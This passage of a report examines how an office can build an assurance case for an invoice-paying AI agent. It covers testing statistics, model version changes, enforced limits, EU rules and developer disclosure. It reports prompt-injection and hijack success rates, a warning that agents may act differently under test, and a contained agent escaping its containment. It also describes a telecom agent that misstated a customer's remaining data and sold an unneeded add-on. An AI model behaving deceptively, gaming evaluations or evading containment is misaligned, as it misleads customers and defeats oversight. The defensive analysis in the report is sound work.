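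Writing 150,000 realistic and genuinely different situations, and establishing the right outcome for each, would be much harder than running the agent through them. If each desktop run takes five minutes, 150,000 runs take 12,500 hours, which 100 virtual machines could complete in just over five days.

Repeating the same situations does not solve this problem. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer service agent, which attempted each of 114 tasks four times. The agent never broke the rule limiting it to one tool call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate. Huang treated only the 114 tasks as independent, which gives a limit of 2.6%. By the same reasoning, running 300 invoices ten times each would support a limit of about 1%, not 0.1%.

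Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. One of the telecom company's rules forbade the agent to restore a phone line after its records showed that the contract had ended. This situation came up in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes, because it checked the outcome and not the steps the agent took. Huang expresses the problem as an inequality:

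P(rule broken) ≤ P(bad outcome) + P(rule broken, but outcome passes)

A test that measures only outcomes gives no information about the last term. An invoice agent that skips the matching step may still pay the right amount on every test invoice. The office would discover the skipped step only when a supplier billed the office for something it hadn't ordered.

### Inputs that represent real use

The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will process. An agent's overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is:

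overall failure rate = Σ (share of inputs of kind i × failure rate on kind i)

Suppose Design B fails on 0.02% of routine invoices and 5% of unusual ones. If 1% of invoices are unusual, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, which meets the standard of 1 in 1,000. If the office takes on new suppliers and the share of unusual invoices rises to 10%, the same agent fails on about 0.52% of invoices, or 1 in 193, which is about seven times as often.

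The office can at least estimate these shares by drawing a random sample from years of invoices, for which it has a record of what it paid. The operating domain also helps, because code can reject many unfamiliar inputs, such as an invoice in euros or one without an order number. But an invoice with a new layout may meet every condition and still cause the model to make a mistake.

Nobody has such an archive for an agent that may be asked anything. The kinds of request are open-ended, and their shares differ between users. Requests also depend on the agent, because people give harder jobs to one that has handled the easy ones. A developer can sample last month's customer requests, which is probably the best evidence available, but an average over all customers is a poor guide to one office. A test suite written in advance covers only the requests its writers thought of.

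An office could limit its claim to the part of Design A's work that it understands, such as paying routine invoices, and test that part thoroughly. The claim would be sound, but it wouldn't cover the unusual requests that were the reason for choosing a general agent.

Even a perfect sample of past invoices doesn't show what attackers will submit, because they choose their inputs after seeing what works. Huang therefore treats a set of attacks as evidence about a separate distribution. The office needs one set of tests for ordinary errors and another for attacks, and it should not average the two sets of results.

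The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may also behave differently when they are being tested. This problem probably remains for Design B but is smaller, because a random sample of genuine invoices gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial desktop with invented companies does.

### When the model changes

Huang defines the system under test as six components: the model and its settings, the prompt, the written policies, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, including the users and the mix of tasks. A change to any of them may change how the agent behaves, so test results for the old combination don't automatically apply to the new one.

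A newer model can be worse at something an office has tested. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score for resistance to known attacks through connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 2 to 37 in 1,000. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 against attacks in coding.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. A bridge or railway signal may stay the same for decades, but a provider may replace a model several times a year. Some products also switch to an older model mid-task, as Anthropic's fallback does.

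The office can ask its provider to keep a particular model version available, but providers eventually retire old versions, and the office then has to repeat its tests. This is a modest job for Design B. The office runs the new model on 3,000 stored invoices, possibly overnight, and compares the answers with the recorded ones. Testing Design A requires a working copy of the mailbox, the accounts software and the bank's website. The test results for Design A can also become outdated without a new model, because the bank may redesign its payment page at any time.

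Rewriting the documents may come to take less work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes that language models review assurance cases against written criteria, with a person still involved. That would help with the paperwork but wouldn't supply missing test results.

### A security case that holds for any model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers a way to avoid much of this repetition. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, as operating systems are designed on the assumption that any program might be hostile. The security argument should then hold whichever model the agent uses. It must not depend on the model resisting attacks, although such resistance is still welcome.

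Under this approach, the office needs to show that the payment service checks every request, that the rules are right, and that nothing the model produces can alter the service. These three points are unaffected if the provider replaces the model. The office does not need to show that the model resists hidden instructions.

The researchers also note that rules can become stricter without invalidating earlier work. If the office lowers Design B's limit from £1,000 to £500, every payment the old rules blocked stays blocked. Lowering a model's temperature setting or giving it a longer list of warnings offers no such guarantee.

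One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever confines it, and the Hugging Face incident partly supports this. The researchers reply that the incident shows the containment was faulty, not that containment is impossible, but they acknowledge that containment is hard to build correctly, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Their reply is therefore more convincing for Design B, where the only exit is a small payment service, than for a desktop with a browser and an office suite.

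A more basic limit is that the approach stops only forbidden actions. The researchers say that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted. They don't address the model's own errors or deceptive behaviour, except where these lead to a forbidden action.

In one of the telecom runs, the agent checked a customer's data use twice, found that 8.7 of 15 gigabytes were gone, and told the customer that there was plenty left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. The sale was below the permitted maximum, and the agent had looked up the price and checked the usage first, as the rules required. A gate that enforced all of those rules would have allowed the sale.

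Design B could likewise overpay a genuine supplier without exceeding its limit, and no rule can prevent this unless the office already has the correct amount on record.

A gate also can't prevent omissions because, as Huang points out, it can refuse an action but can't make one happen. For example, it can block a second payment of the same electricity bill, but it can't ensure that the first is made before the supplier cuts off the office's power.

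### The two cases for the invoice office

In the table, "enforced" means software outside the model guarantees the claim if that software works correctly. "Tested" means the office has only trial results to support the claim, and "assumed" means it must take the claim largely on trust. Design A is the basic version, with the clerk's full access.

| Claim | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to listed suppliers | Tested | Enforced |
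| No payment exceeds £1,000 | Tested | Enforced |
| No order is paid twice | Tested | Enforced |
| Text in an invoice cannot add an action | Tested | Enforced by the fixed program |
| Private correspondence stays in the office | Tested | Enforced, because the reader has no access to it |
| Unsuitable invoices go to a clerk | Tested | Enforced for conditions that code can check, otherwise tested |
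| The amount paid is the amount owed | Tested | Tested, up to the limit |
| Suppliers receive their money on time | Tested | Tested |
| Future work resembles the test cases | Assumed | Assumed, with past invoices as support |
| The supplier list and purchase orders are correct | Assumed | Assumed |
| The provider has not changed the model | Assumed | Assumed |

Changing the model puts every "tested" entry in doubt. For Design A, those entries were all the evidence the office had. Design B keeps its first five guarantees, and the office has to repeat only the tests on reading, routing and timing.

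The "enforced" entries still depend on the quality of the code. Somebody has to review the payment service, try to bypass it, and check that no other program holds the bank credentials. This is ordinary software assurance, which is imperfect but has well-established methods. It is much easier for a service with a few hundred lines of code than for an entire desktop.

The office can improve Design A's case. If it uses a bank login that can't release payments, the claim that no money leaves without a person's approval becomes enforced. A person must then check every payment manually, which risks approval fatigue. If the bank also restricts payments to a list of approved payees, the first row becomes enforced too. Each change brings Design A closer to Design B on payments, but email and files remain in the "tested" column.

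### Laws that depend on a stated use

The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to state what their systems are for. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

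The high-risk uses include credit assessment, employment and education, as the National Law Review notes. Paying a company's suppliers is not among them, so an agent that its maker consistently presents as a tool for invoices would normally fall outside the category.

Under the draft guidelines, a general agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. A company that advertises a desktop agent for "any office task" could therefore take on the duties that apply to high-risk systems because some customers might use it to rank job applicants, even if one office uses it only to pay invoices.

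If the office started using an invoice agent to assess customers' credit, it could change the agent's intended purpose and take on a provider's legal obligations.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

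Medical device law relies on the same idea but creates a different incentive. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device's intended purpose comes from the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A company that sells software for measuring tumours has to provide clinical evidence for that use, but general-purpose software doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor uses it. Developers can therefore avoid the duty to provide evidence by making no medical claim. The regulation gives them only one reason to state a medical use, which is that they can't lawfully sell a product as a medical device without doing so.

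EU payment rules focus on the transaction rather than the software's purpose. The technical standards on strong customer authentication, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, require most online payments to have an authentication code that works only for a specific amount and payee, both of which the payer must be able to see. If an agent later changed either one, the code would become invalid. One exemption covers payees on a trusted list that the payer has approved, which resembles Design B's supplier list. The code offers little protection if the agent can read it and complete the authentication itself.

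### Government guidance on agents

Joint guidance released on 1 May is blunter than any of these laws (CISA, 2026). It comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be simplified or abolished instead of being given to an agent.

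The procurement scenario in the guidance is close to Design A. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

A strict reading of the guidance would also rule out Design B, because paying bills is a sensitive task. A more practical reading is that the office must make the task low-risk by limiting payees and amounts, which only Design B does. The agencies don't say how much money an agent may handle before a task stops being low-risk, so each organisation has to decide.

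Singapore's approach also begins with the choice of task. In May, the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to version 1.5. Under the framework, organisations should select suitable uses, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define when a person must approve its actions, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has begun work on how to identify agents and control their permissions. This work isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and procurement standards.

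All three efforts favour limited access, but none provides a pass-or-fail test for agents. An office that follows them will have a better design but still need its own evidence.

### What developers disclose

An office that buys an agent depends on the agent's developer for much of that evidence. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results, sandboxing and known incidents, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

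| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools, including Claude Code | 12 | 44% |
| Browser and computer-use agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

Narrower access makes an assurance case easier to build, but evidently doesn't lead developers to publish one. Business workflow agents tend to have the most restricted actions of the three types, yet their developers disclosed the least. This comparison is only indirect evidence about products like Microsoft's Payables Agent, because the index excluded agents designed for a single field.

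Many business platforms publish certificates of compliance with data security standards instead. These are useful evidence of how a company protects its servers, but not of how often its agent makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had run penetration tests for its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Customers also configure the agents on these platforms, so the developer can't test the finished product in advance.

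Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are general agents from large AI companies. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. An office might therefore find more published evidence for Design A than for a commercial version of Design B, although it would need less evidence for Design B.

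The published figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat examined the safety documents that four developers released in spring 2026. Anthropic reported attack success rates for tool use, coding, screen control and browser use. OpenAI gave one score, for known attacks through connectors. Google published no figures for prompt injection, and Meta tested its protective software on AgentDojo rather than a model in a product.

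Even a detailed system card may describe a different product from the one an office buys. In Anthropic's browser tests, 31.5% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applies to Claude in Chrome and Cowork. According to VentureBeat, developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards. A company that builds a narrow invoice agent on the API therefore can't use the 0.5% figure in its assurance case. It has to test the agent against attacks itself or rely on limits that hold even when an attack succeeds.
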